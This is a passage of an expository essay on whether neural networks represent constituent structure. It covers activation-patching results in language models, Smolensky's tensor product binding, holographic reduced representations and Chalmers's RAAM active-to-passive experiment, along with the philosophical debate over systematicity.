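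When asked to complete the second sentence, 72.3 per cent of participants repeated the country after a context of this kind, compared with 28.2 per cent after a plain list of the countries. Boguraev and colleagues also tested twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. The models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and most of those with more than about 400 million showed the same contrast.

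In the patching experiment, the models read that Maria would go to France or Spain for physics, or to Germany or France for maths, followed by "She will go to Spain or France or Germany or France". The order matters because these models read from left to right. The first France in the second sentence comes after Spain, so it belongs with physics, and the last comes after Germany, so it belongs with maths. The researchers copied the activations from one of these two positions into another run, at the end of an ambiguous "She will go to France", and measured how likely the model was to continue with "for physics" or "for math".

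Across a wide range of models, copying the activations for "France" from the physics context raised the probability of "for physics", and copying them from the maths context raised the probability of "for math". The word was always "France", so the difference must come from contextual information in the copied activations, and the models' output depends on that information. This is good evidence for Smolensky's idea that a symbol's context can be inside it.

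Word order also affected the models' use of context, but apparently not people's. The models were less likely to repeat the country when the second pair appeared as "France or Germany" in the context and as "Germany or France" in the completion. In Llama2-7B, attention heads that specialise in continuing repeated sequences attended strongly to the second France mainly when the order matched. Boguraev and colleagues found no significant order effect in people, but suspect that hurried participants made the data noisy.

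Patching the whole activation at a position cannot show whether "France for physics" is one indivisible pattern or a France component plus a physics component. Lormand's conjunctive reading predicts that each component can be changed without changing the other. One could test this by replacing only the supposed physics component with the maths one, checking that the model still treats the country as France, and then making the same replacement in the pattern for Spain.

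## Tensor products: binding each part to its position

Adding a France component to a physics component might be enough at a single token position, but a pattern for a whole sentence has to keep several such pairs apart. Addition alone loses the pairings, so Hinton and colleagues preferred to bind each filler to its role before adding them. In work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, Smolensky gave this idea an exact mathematical form in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

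### Multiply, then add

To encode a structure, one first lists its roles and their fillers. The string "aba" has a in the first position, b in the second and a in the third. "John loves Mary" has John as agent and Mary as patient. (The verb would have a role of its own, but it is the same in all the sentences below, so the example leaves it out.) Every filler and every role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector and keeps all the products. This list of products is the tensor product of the two vectors, also known as the outer product, and its symbol is ⊗. The pattern for the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

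s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ

Suppose that John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1). Then

- John ⊗ agent = (1×1, 1×1, 0×1, 0×1) = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- Mary ⊗ patient = (0×1, 0×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (0, 0, 1, −1)

and the pattern for "John loves Mary" is their sum, (1, 1, 1, −1). For "Mary loves John", the bindings are Mary ⊗ agent = (0, 0, 1, 1) and John ⊗ patient = (1, −1, 0, 0), which add up to (1, −1, 1, 1). The two sentences now have different patterns, although both come from the same four vectors.

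The patterns for John as agent and John as patient are at right angles to each other, so a researcher comparing them directly would find nothing in common. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warn that a search for individually meaningful vectors may miss relational information of this kind. But both patterns are made by multiplying the same John vector by a role vector, so they are not the unrelated primitives that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. A network that can multiply and add the vectors for a sentence with John as agent has what it needs to represent the sentence with John as patient. Whether any law guarantees that it can do so is a separate dispute.

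Many older codes are special cases of tensor products. If each role vector has a single active unit, the binding units divide into pools, one for each role, and each pool holds a copy of its filler's vector. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time, with one pool for each position. Smolensky was mainly interested in the opposite case, where every binding unit helps represent every filler in every role.

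### Getting the fillers back

The four numbers for "John loves Mary" are easier to follow as a table, with a row for each number in the filler vectors and a column for each number in the role vectors.

| | Role unit 1 | Role unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filler unit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filler unit 2 | 1 | −1 |

To find the agent, we multiply each row by the agent vector (1, 1), entry by entry, and add up the products. The first row gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the second gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the result is (2, 0), twice John's vector. The patient vector (1, −1) gives (0, 2), twice Mary's vector. For "Mary loves John", the same calculations give (0, 2) for the agent and (2, 0) for the patient.

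This works because the two role vectors are at right angles. In general, unbinding f ⊗ r with a vector u gives (r·u)f, the filler multiplied by the dot product of r and u. Unbinding a sum of these products gives the sum of the fillers, each multiplied by the dot product of its own role with u. To recover only the agent, u must have a dot product of 1 with the agent vector and 0 with every other role vector. Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

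Unbinding can be exact when role vectors are linearly independent, even if they aren't at right angles. If patient were (1, 0), "John loves Mary" would be (1, 1, 1, 0), and unbinding with the agent vector itself would give (2, 1), which is twice John plus Mary. Unbinding with (0, 1) instead would give (1, 0), which is John. But if a third role, recipient, had the vector (1, 0) alongside the original agent (1, 1) and patient (1, −1), no unbinding vector could isolate it, because recipient would be half of agent plus half of patient. John as recipient would then have the same pattern as a half-strength "John loves John".

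Exact unbinding therefore needs at least as many role units as there are roles in use. Beyond that limit, or when a network unbinds with the role vectors themselves, fillers intrude on each other's roles. Smolensky calculated that if the role vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, the average intrusion of one binding on another is about √(2/(π(N − 1))) for N role units, or 0.08 for 101 units. About 13 bindings then fit before the expected intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler. This estimate is pessimistic because intrusions can be positive or negative and partly cancel. A bank of separate pools, by contrast, stores bindings perfectly until it is full, and then cannot store any more.

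One can also use a filler to find its role. Multiplying each column of the table by John's vector gives (1, 1), the agent vector. For "John loves John", this gives (2, 0), the sum of the agent and patient vectors.

Later units can use the bindings without first unbinding them. A unit that should switch on only when John is the agent can use John ⊗ agent, which is (1, 1, 0, 0), as its weights, with a threshold of 1.

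| Sentence | Pattern | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 |
| John loves John | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Mary loves John | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Mary loves Mary | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 |

A single unit still cannot make some distinctions. The patterns for "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary" add up to (2, 0, 2, 0), and so do the patterns for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". No choice of weights and threshold can therefore make a unit switch on for the first pair and stay off for the second, for the same reason that no unit could pick out two opposite corners among the four dots on a plane. Smolensky noted that this limit also applies to the four strings ax, bx, ay and by, whatever vectors are chosen for the bindings. Such distinctions take an extra layer, even though tensor products record which filler goes with which role.

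### Sentences inside sentences

Binding each part to its position solves the problem for one sentence, but the problem returns when two sentences are represented together. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to features like John-agent applies here too, since swapping the patients of two sentences leaves the same four bindings in total. Smolensky describes this difficulty for pairs of letters, where ab and cd together have the same representation as ad and cb.

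One remedy is to define a letter's role by its neighbours. If a has the role "followed by b" and c has the role "followed by d", the two pairs no longer get mixed up. But a code that lists each letter with its left and right neighbours cannot distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa", because both contain an a at the start, an a at the end and an a between two other a's.

The more general remedy is to treat a whole pattern as a filler and bind it again. In "Ann thinks that John loves Mary", the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1) could fill the patient role of thinking. Its tensor product with (1, −1) is the eight-number pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1). To find who loves Mary, one unbinds the patient of thinking, which gives a multiple of (1, 1, 1, −1), and then unbinds the agent from that.

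Each level of nesting multiplies the number of units by the number of role units. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, a simple sentence takes 1,000 binding units, a sentence inside a sentence takes 10,000, and five levels take ten million. In the small example, Ann's binding has four numbers and the embedded sentence's has eight, so the two cannot simply be added. A network needs either a separate block of units for each depth or some way of making all the patterns equally long.

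Smolensky worked out the case of binary trees in which every position has its own role, such as "the left branch of the right branch". LISP, a programming language that stores data in such trees, has operations that return a tree's left half, return its right half, and join two trees into one. Each of these corresponds to a fixed linear operation on the vectors. For example, one matrix turns the pattern for any tree into the pattern for its left half. The representation again becomes large, since the number of positions at the bottom doubles with each level, reaching 1,024 after ten.

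With enough units, the tensor product construction therefore ensures that parts can be recovered and recombined, and that different arrangements have different patterns. The parts may still have no effect on what a network does.

### Can a summed part cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the activation patterns combined in a tensor product cannot act as constituents. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes, or in their terms "tokens", the word "John". When a network represents the same sentence, only the summed activations exist in the network, and the separate vectors for John and Mary exist only in the theorist's calculation. Since those vectors do not exist in the network, they cannot cause anything there, and no process can respond to the one for John. On this view, tensor products represent constituent structure, as a description might, but do not have any.

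*Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* uses a numerical example to contrast concatenation with the tensor product. Placing the vectors (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.6) side by side gives a list that contains both, but neither appears in their outer product, which begins 0.07, 0.04, 0.06.

The worked example makes the objection look weaker than it is. Because John's vector is (1, 0), the first two binding units hold a copy of John's role, (1, 1), and the last two hold a copy of Mary's. This is no longer true if both units help represent both people, as when John is (1, 1), Mary is (1, −1), and the agent and patient vectors are unchanged.

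| | Pattern |
|---|---|
| John ⊗ agent | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Mary ⊗ patient | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| John loves Mary | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| Mary loves John | (2, 0, 0, −2) |

In "John loves Mary", John as agent contributes 1 to the second unit and Mary as patient contributes −1, so the unit is at 0. It would also be at 0 if it had received no contributions, so its value alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

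Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, defends the objection as part of an argument that honeybees have a kind of language of thought. A network multiplies a whole vector by a matrix at the level of representations, and single activations by single weights at the level below. Neither level includes an operation on John's vector. Tetzlaff also considers Smolensky's comparison of tensor products to musical chords. The notes of a chord make up a single complex wave, yet the ear can pick them out. In a similar example, someone records a chord on a single-track tape. The magnetic pattern that each note would have left by itself is nowhere on the tape. Tetzlaff concludes, following Fodor and McLaughlin, that "counterfactual causes cannot have actual effects".

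That is true, but the connectionist does not need a counterfactual cause. Suppose the tape plays next to a tuning fork for middle C. The fork rings if the chord includes middle C and stays quiet if it doesn't. The actual magnetic pattern makes the fork ring, and the amount of middle C in that pattern determines whether it rings. A tuning fork responds to one component of a sound because of how it is made, and later units can respond to one component of an activation pattern because of their weights.

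A unit's input from a sum of patterns is the sum of its inputs from each pattern, so replacing John with Bill as the agent changes the input of a unit with weights w by w·(Bill ⊗ agent) − w·(John ⊗ agent), whoever the patient is. In the distributed example, a unit with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) receives 4 from "John loves Mary" and 0 from "Mary loves John". Subtracting John ⊗ agent from the activations of "John loves Mary" leaves (1, −1, −1, 1), which reduces the unit's input to 0. An experimenter can do this subtraction even though no separate group of units represents John.

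A constituent's vector can also be literally present or absent without any difference in behaviour. If agent were (1, 0) and patient (0, 1), the binding units would form two pools, one containing an exact copy of John's vector and the other an exact copy of Mary's. A later unit with weights of 2 throughout the agent pool and 0 elsewhere would again receive 4 for "John loves Mary" and 0 for "Mary loves John". Smolensky points out that networks with local, semi-local and fully distributed codes behave in matching ways, with a few qualifications, if every unit's activity is a weighted sum. It is hard to believe that only tokened vectors can have effects, because John's vector would then have an effect in the network with separate pools but not in the earlier one, even though both respond identically to every sentence.

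Aydede adds that Fodor and McLaughlin assert their causal claim more than they argue for it. They present it as a fact about how physical systems work, not as a point of logic, and they support it mainly by asking how else a process could be sensitive to structure. The weighted sum above is one answer, at least for simple responses.

Critics of the objection disagree about what would follow from its failure. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, reserves "constituent" for parts that are tokened with the whole, and concludes that tensor products are a real alternative to classical symbols because they have no such parts. Aydede concludes that a network of this kind, if it works, has a language of thought. A logical notation needs rules that build complex sentences out of simpler ones, never give two different sentences the same form, and can be run in reverse,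 but it does not need to write the simpler sentences inside the complex ones. Aydede and Guarini could agree on all the facts about a given network, and they disagree largely about how much "classical" should cover. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, described Smolensky's vectors as encodings of classical trees. As Tetzlaff puts the worry, the trees belong to the theory and play no causal role in the network.

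### Which way of splitting the sum is the real one?

The appeal to weighted sums has a more serious weakness, which is that it works for every way of splitting a vector. Like (3, 4, 3), the plain sum of three word vectors, (1, 1, 1, −1) splits in endlessly many ways, most of them into parts that stand for nothing. Allowing only sums of fillers bound to roles does not settle the matter either, because

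(1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, −1) ⊗ (0, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, −1) = (1, 1, 1, −1).

If another network used the vectors (1, 1) for Bill, (1, −1) for Sally, (1, 0) for agent and (0, 1) for patient, this pattern would be its code for "Bill loves Sally".

Guarini replies that a network's wiring determines which way of dividing a pattern counts, as it does in a classical machine. One could divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", but a classical machine divides it at the spaces because its designers built it to. Likewise, a tensor product network divides its patterns into fillers and roles because its designers gave it circuits for doing so.

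The comparison is fair, but it turns a general claim about vectors into a claim about a particular network's weights, which has to be checked. In the original example, the unit for John as agent has weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and receives an input of 2 from "John loves Mary". Splitting the pattern into John as agent and Mary as patient attributes all of this input to John and none to Mary. Splitting it into Bill as agent and Sally as patient attributes 1 to each. The John-and-Mary split fits this unit better because it separates the part of the pattern that affects the unit from the part that doesn't.

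One unit alone cannot single out one way of splitting the pattern, however. Its weights on the last two activations are zero, so it also receives 2 from (1, 1, 5, 5) and 0 from (0, 0, −4, −6), which add up to the same pattern. Suppose the network also has units for John as patient, Mary as agent and Mary as patient, with weights from the corresponding tensor products. Only (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 2 to the unit for John as agent and 0 to the other three. Later units can therefore single out one split together if there are enough of them and they respond to different bindings.

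Such a set is significant partly because of nonlinear steps. Thresholds let the unit for John as agent switch on for some sentences and not for others, and the rest of the network can act on the difference. In a network with no thresholds, the activations of the four units would be just another vector, which could be split in infinitely many ways.

But nonlinear steps also weaken the argument from weighted sums, because a nonlinear response to a sum need not equal the sum of the responses to its parts. This is not always a problem. Suppose a unit has weights (1, 1, 1, −1) and a threshold of 3. John as agent and Mary as patient each add 2 to its input, so the unit stays off when it receives only one of them and switches on when it receives both. Each part's contribution to the input is still fixed, and a unit that detects John's loving Mary should depend on both parts.

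More damage occurs when a nonlinear function changes the binding units' values before later units receive them. In the fully distributed code, "Mary loves John" is (2, 0, 0, −2) and "Mary loves Mary" is (2, 0, −2, 0). If each binding unit replaces negative values with zero, both become (2, 0, 0, 0). Unbinding the agent then gives (2, 0), an equal mixture of John and Mary, and no later unit can recover whom Mary loves. The argument from weighted sums is therefore strongest for patterns like those in a transformer's residual stream, which layers build up by addition. It provides little evidence about a pattern that passes through several nonlinear layers. In that case, only an intervention can establish whether changing John's pattern still has a predictable effect.

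### Who does the binding?

So far a human has chosen the roles, assigned the vectors and carried out the multiplication. Smolensky writes that before a network is trained to map sentences to their parsed forms, the modeller "must convert the symbolic inputs and outputs to their vector representations". In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, he also explains that the analyst, not necessarily the network, constructs the vector for a complex tree from the vectors for its parts.

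Smolensky also designed a network that performs binding. A junction between each filler unit and each role unit multiplies their activations and sends the product to a binding unit. If the binding units accumulate what they receive, the network can bind John to agent, then Mary to patient, using the same connections each time. The junctions also work in reverse, so placing a role vector on the role units produces the matching filler on the filler units. The circuit computes the bindings, but something else must first determine that John is the agent and present the two vectors together.

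Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, object that tensor systems compose only with this kind of help from the modeller. They go further and argue that a brain that bound by multiplication could not achieve the compositionality of human thought at all. Their argument concerns the independence of a variable from its value. A fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin are both fuzzy, and people in their experiments judged such pairs to be similar because of what they shared, even when the things themselves were not alike. For tensor products,

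(cactus ⊗ fuzzy)·(penguin ⊗ fuzzy) = (cactus·penguin) × (fuzzy·fuzzy),

so if the vectors for cactus and penguin are at right angles, the similarity is zero however fuzzy both of them are.

This is a sound objection to using the dot product of two whole patterns as a model of similarity judgements. It less clearly rules out tensor products, because later units need not compare whole patterns. Let cactus be (1, 0), penguin (0, 1) and fuzzy (1, 1). The two bindings are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and a unit with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) receives 2 from each. But if a new fuzzy thing has the vector (1, −1), its binding is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the same unit receives 0. No single weighted sum detects fuzziness in every possible filler. A network could instead unbind with the fuzzy vector and check whether the result is nonzero, which works for any filler but takes a nonlinear step. Martin and Doumas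 are therefore right that the shared role is not automatically available, although a network with suitable further machinery could make it available.

The complaint about the modeller is harder to answer by designing circuits. Stewart and Eliasmith, in *Compositionality and biologically plausible models*, expect a theory of the brain to explain how neurons quickly construct and transform such structures, as well as how they store them. More hand-built circuits would not explain where the circuits come from. The best answer would be a network that learns to form tensor products through training, as McCoy (2025) hypothesises that networks do.

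### Keeping the pattern the same size

Each tensor product binding makes an outer product, so representations grow with the depth of the structure. This is a separate problem with a well-developed solution. Vector symbolic architectures compress the outer product back to the length of the original vectors. Gosmann and Eliasmith (2019) treat keeping this length through every operation as the defining feature of these architectures.

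Tony Plate developed holographic reduced representations, which compress the tensor product by circular convolution. If the positions in a vector run from 0 to n − 1, position k of the result is the sum of all products fᵢrⱼ for which i + j equals k or k + n. This turns n² products into n sums of n products each. *Symbolic, Distributed, and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* credits Plate with analysing how such codes hold structural information and how to retrieve it.

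A simpler scheme keeps only the products of numbers in the same position, but this adds noise when a filler is recovered. Suppose every filler and role is a random list of n numbers, each either 1 or −1. The code for "John loves Mary" is then the product of John and agent, position by position, plus the product of Mary and patient. Multiplying by the agent vector again turns the first term back into John, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. The second term becomes Mary × patient × agent, which looks like another random list. The result is John's vector plus noise of the same size, so about half of its numbers are zero.

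A network can still identify John by comparing the noisy result with every word it has stored. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions and averages the products. John scores about 1 and every other word scores about 0, with a typical error of about √(k/n) for k bindings and vectors of n numbers. With 10,000 numbers, the error is about 0.01 for a couple of bindings and 0.1 for a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many numbers. Unbinding a tensor product would be exact for suitable roles, but the product of two 10,000-number vectors would have 100 million numbers, and one more level of nesting would bring it to a trillion.

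Keeping the size fixed therefore requires a clean-up step, in which a stored copy of John's vector replaces the noisy one. The step matters most in nested structures, where the noise from one unbinding would otherwise carry over into the next. After the clean-up, John's vector is active on a group of units, so it is tokened in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense, but only after the network has unbound it from the sentence. If a network had to do this before every operation, it would work much like a classical machine that stores its sentences in compressed form. But a network can also operate on the whole pattern without unbinding anything. In the small tensor code, for example, reversing the signs of the second and fourth activations turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", and the same operation exchanges agent and patient for any other pair of fillers.

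## Turning active sentences into passive ones without taking them apart

In the small tensor code, reversing two signs exchanges agent and patient because a person chose two role vectors that differ only in the sign of one number. In 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers trained a network to perform a comparable operation on codes that another network had learned. As Chalmers (1993) describes in *Connectionism and compositionality*, his network turned sentences such as "John loves Michael" into "Michael is loved by John". It worked on the pattern for the whole sentence, with no step that recovered John, Michael or the verb.

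### Squeezing a tree into thirteen numbers

Chalmers encoded the sentences with a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM). Jordan Pollack invented the RAAM and presented it in *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* (1988) as a way for networks to develop fixed-length patterns for trees of varying size. An auto-associative network learns to reproduce its input as its output, which is difficult because the input has to pass through a smaller group of hidden units. Chalmers's version had 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units.

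The input units form three groups of 13, one for each branch of a node in the tree, and every word has its own pattern over 13 units. "John loves Michael" is a single node with three branches. The network receives the three word patterns together, and the resulting hidden pattern is the code for the sentence. The passive sentence has a deeper tree and takes three steps:

1. Compress "is", "loved" and an empty branch into 13 numbers.
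2. Compress "by", "John" and an empty branch into another 13 numbers.
3. Put Michael's pattern on one input group and the two compressed phrases on the others, and compress again.

To decode the sentence, one places the final pattern on the hidden units and reads the three groups of outputs. One group gives Michael. The other two give the compressed phrases, and placing each phrase back on the hidden units in turn produces its words.

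A RAAM compresses a phrase into a pattern the same length as a word's, so the phrase can take a word's place in a larger tree. Nesting therefore doesn't lengthen the pattern, whereas it does lengthen a tensor product. But a RAAM is not guaranteed to recover the words exactly, and its accuracy depends on its training. We also cannot assume that each word adds a fixed amount to the whole, as we can with a tensor product, because a RAAM applies a nonlinear function at every compression.

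### Fifty out of fifty

Chalmers used five names and five verbs. Any name could be subject or object, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 active sentences, each with one passive counterpart. Chalmers first trained the RAAM until it could encode and decode all 250 sentences. A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, then learned to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive counterpart. It trained on 75 randomly chosen pairs.

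Chalmers tested this transformation network by giving it the codes for the other 50 active sentences and passing its output to the RAAM's decoder. The decoder produced the correct passive sentence in all 50 cases. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, also worked every time.

A network that had memorised 75 unrelated pairs could only have guessed at the other 50. Picking at random from the 125 passive sentences would get fewer than one of those 50 right on average. The weights must therefore treat sentences of the same structure in the same way.

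Chalmers meant the experiment to challenge Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a process can respond to structure only if the parts are explicitly present. A network that first unpacked each pattern into its parts would still be working classically, but the transformation network doesn't do this. Chalmers concluded that it responds to structure without implementing a classical algorithm. He did not intend the experiment as a model of how people learn the passive, since people can learn it without first hearing more than half of all possible sentences.

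Chalmers also argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument wrongly assumed that each concept has its own fixed place in a network. Under that assumption, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" do activate the same units. But everyone agrees that a network can implement a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can write any symbol anywhere on its tape, so the assumption cannot hold for all networks. It does not hold for a RAAM either, where a word's effect on the pattern varies with its position in the tree.

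### Is there a 5 in 1944?

The experiment fits a distinction that van Gelder (1989) drew in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*. In a concatenative scheme, the whole contains its parts as classical constituents, as "P & Q" contains "P". A scheme is functionally compositional if general and reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from it, whether or not the whole contains them.

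Van Gelder's example is Gödel numbering, which codes a logical formula as a product of prime numbers. Suppose the symbol for "not" has the number 3 and P has the number 5. "Not P" is then 2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944. Factorising 1944 gives back the exponents 3 and 5, and their primes, 2 and 3, give the order of the symbols. But the numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5. Van Gelder sums this up as "representations of structure need not be structured representations", and places Pollack's memory and Smolensky's tensor products in the same category as Gödel numbering.

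A functionally compositional code by definition allows its parts to be recovered, so it must encode different arrangements differently. The definition doesn't specify whether a later process can use a part without recovering it first. Gödel numbers allow this for some operations. If Q has the number 7, multiplying by 9 replaces P with Q in the second position without any factorising, since 1944 × 9 = 17,496 = 2³ × 3⁷. But no fixed multiplier exchanges the symbols in two positions for every formula. Turning 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ into 2ᵇ × 3ᵃ means multiplying by (3/2)ᵃ⁻ᵇ, so one needs to know something about the exponents first. Passivisation requires an exchange of this kind. Chalmers added to van Gelder's distinction a learned code in which one fixed set of weights could make the exchange.

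### How new were the fifty sentences?

The test sentences were new to the transformation network but not to the RAAM, which had trained on all 250 sentences. Its decoder had therefore already been trained to reproduce every correct answer. This training alone does not explain the result, because it never paired active sentences with passive ones. But the transformation network did start with an encoding that had already been fitted to the test sentences.

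According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, Chalmers found that a RAAM generalised poorly after training on only a random sample of the sentences. The paper attributes this more to the choice of word patterns than to the architecture, and reports 100 per cent generalisation with a different choice. Blank, Meeden and Marshall ran a similar experiment in which a network turned "X chases Y" into "Y flees X". Hammerton (1998) reports in *Exploiting Holistic Computation* that the network succeeded on all the test sentences that its encoder had trained on and on 75 per cent of those that were new to the encoder too. Each group had only four sentences, so the difference is one sentence.

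New sentences can also differ in how new they are. *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) distinguishes three degrees of systematicity according to what a network can handle after training.

| Degree | Sentences the network can handle |
|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations of words, each in a position it also filled in training |
| Quasi | The same, plus sentences inside sentences, if each embedded word filled the same position in some simple training sentence |
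| Strong | Sentences with words in positions they never filled in training |

Hadley argues that people meet the strong standard from early childhood. A girl at the zoo asks what an otter is, and her mother points to one. Soon the girl can say that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

Chalmers's experiment did not test for this. The RAAM had trained on every word in each of its slots, and the transformation network almost certainly had too. Each name is the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences and the object of 25, and each verb appears in 25. A word would be missing from one of its slots in training only if all 25 sentences with the word in that slot were among the 50 that Chalmers held back. With a random split, the chance of this happening to at least one of the 15 combinations of word and slot is about one in 70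 billion. Typically, a word would have filled each of its slots 15 times. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of weak systematicity but none of anything stronger.

There is also a reason to expect such networks to fail the stronger test. The name John enters the RAAM through one group of input units when it is the subject and through another when it is the object. The two groups have separate weights, whereas a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position. If each word has its own unit in each group, training on John as subject never adjusts the weights from John's unit in the object group. Phillips (2000) draws this conclusion in *Constituent similarity and systematicity* for feedforward networks and several kinds of recurrent ones.

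Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, tried to get around this by using codes that a RAAM had already learned. Their network turned formulas such as "P implies Q" into "not P, or Q", and it also gave the right answer for formulas with a symbol, S, that never appeared in training. According to Phillips, Hadley objected that the input marked the role of every symbol, including S, that training had covered every combination of the other symbols, and that the code for S happened to fall between the codes for P and Q. Hadley called the result a borderline case, which seems fair.

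Phillips doubts that similar codes could ever be enough. Learning colour names might give "red" and "green" similar patterns, so that what a network learns about one carries over to the other. But anyone told that John painted the chair mango can say what colour the chair is, even if they have only known "mango" as the name of a fruit. They can do the same with "aka", the Japanese word for red, without knowing what it means.

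### Were the parts really gone?

Chalmers and van Gelder both assumed that a RAAM's patterns do not contain the words. In 1994 Imre Balogh tested this on the codes from Chalmers's experiment by disabling one unit at a time and seeing which words the RAAM then decoded wrongly. If every unit had helped to encode every word, the errors would have been spread fairly evenly, but they were not. Hammerton reports that largely separate groups of units held the contents of each position, and that one further unit marked the sentence as active or passive. Balogh could also edit the codes directly, much like a string of symbols.

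The best-known example of processing without explicit constituents seems to have had constituents after all, and nearly concatenative ones. This removes much of its force against Fodor and McLaughlin, who never denied that a process can respond to parts that are physically there. Balogh's result does support the idea that activation patterns can act as constituents. Training produced a code with a separate pattern for each word, although nobody had designed it to, and damaging a pattern mainly affected its own word. However, this evidence concerns the decoder. To show the same for the transformation network, one would have to alter the group for John in the active code and check that only John's place in the passive sentence changed.

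Hammerton cautions that other RAAMs may not work like this, since a harder task could force the network to mix its words. Hammerton also defends part of Chalmers's claim. The transformation still acts on all the words at once and never has to search for any of them, wherever they are stored. But a conventional computer with one processor for each item in a list could rearrange the list in the same way, so working without an extraction step cannot be what separates networks from symbol systems.

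### Can a shortcut follow a general rule?

*Connectionist Languages of Thought* presents a dilemma for codes whose parts are not physically present. Lormand imagines little men in the head who write thoughts as sentences on blackboards and, to save space, store them as abbreviations with no internal structure. If they expand the abbreviations whenever they need to reason, they are reasoning with ordinary structured sentences, and the abbreviations are only a means of storage. If they instead connect abbreviations directly to each other, they cannot apply a rule such as "if I want some X and there is some in container Y, find container Y". They would need one connection for coffee in cups, another for tea in bags and another for spark plugs in warehouses.

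This is true of arbitrary abbreviations, but codes that resemble each other in systematic ways can share connections. Chalmers's transformation network has 13 × 13 + 13 × 13 = 338 weights between its units, and it handled 50 sentences without having learned a separate connection for any of them. It followed a general rule, at least over five names and five verbs. But Lormand's X can be anything a person might want, including something they heard of a minute ago, and the experiment gives no evidence that the network could passivise a sentence containing a word outside its vocabulary.

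Balogh's analysis suggests that the network avoided the dilemma because its codes still contained the words, so it did not have to regenerate them. Lormand counts active units in different places as literal parts of a symbol. On that view, Chalmers's codes would belong to a very small language of thought.

### Does systematicity have to follow from the architecture?

Fodor and McLaughlin would not have accepted a perfect score on any of these tests as an explanation. A reviewer of their 1990 paper asked whether Smolensky could simply build mechanisms that respond to the parts without making them explicit. They answered that this missed the point, because they held it to be a law of nature that anyone who can think aRb, where R is a relation such as loving, can also think bRa. A working network shows that this is possible, but they wanted an explanation of why it must be so.

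They thought that classical architecture passes this test, because a machine that writes down aRb already has all the parts of bRa. They granted that one could wire a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa. But one could just as well wire it so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent zSq, or something else unrelated. An architecture that allows all of these equally does not explain why minds that can represent either aRb or bRa can always represent the other.

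Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody infers from this that human systematicity is an accident. The relevant comparison is with the same kind of mind growing up in different conditions. A complete explanation would identify a property that makes any network that has it systematic, and show that development reliably produces this property. Chalmers admitted that connectionists had no account of development. To show that the demand for necessity was misplaced, he imagined two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, who complain that cognitive theories permit conditioning but do not require it.

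Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, questioned whether the classical architecture itself passes the test. A machine with a, R and b on its tape can produce bRa only if it also has a procedure for combining them that way. A program that only allows John to come first would store all three symbols of "John loves Mary" but never produce "Mary loves John". The classical explanation therefore relies on background algorithms, just as the connectionist one relies on weights. Natural selection could have produced either, and once either is in place, the system is necessarily systematic, in the same sense of necessity.

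McLaughlin objected in 1993 that Chalmers's network left out details such as the change in the verb's ending, and that it owed its success to training. Hadley answered that Fodor and Pylyshyn's own examples involved only reordering parts and taking structures apart, and that evolution might have wired in the weights that Chalmers had to train. Hadley also doubted the law of systematicity, because children seem only partly systematic early in language learning.

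Hadley is right that neither architecture makes systematicity inevitable, but the classical one comes slightly closer. A programmer who writes one general rule for combining symbols has to add a restriction to make the machine unsystematic. Chalmers's network became systematic only after training on 60 per cent of the possible pairs, using a code that already covered the rest. Hadley accepts that the classical explanation may well be more transparent. A connectionist explanation needs evidence that ordinary training reliably leads to suitable weights, and a single network with ten names and verbs cannot provide that evidence.

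## Networks that copy and reverse lists

Since 2018, researchers have looked for constituents in hundreds of networks that learn to copy, reverse or otherwise rearrange short lists of letters or digits. A list such as Q, M, Z consists only of its items and their order, so a network that can reverse it must store both. Researchers don't build role vectors, or circuits for multiplying them, into these networks. With so many networks, they can test whether ordinary training reliably produces a code with parts, which Chalmers's single network could not show.

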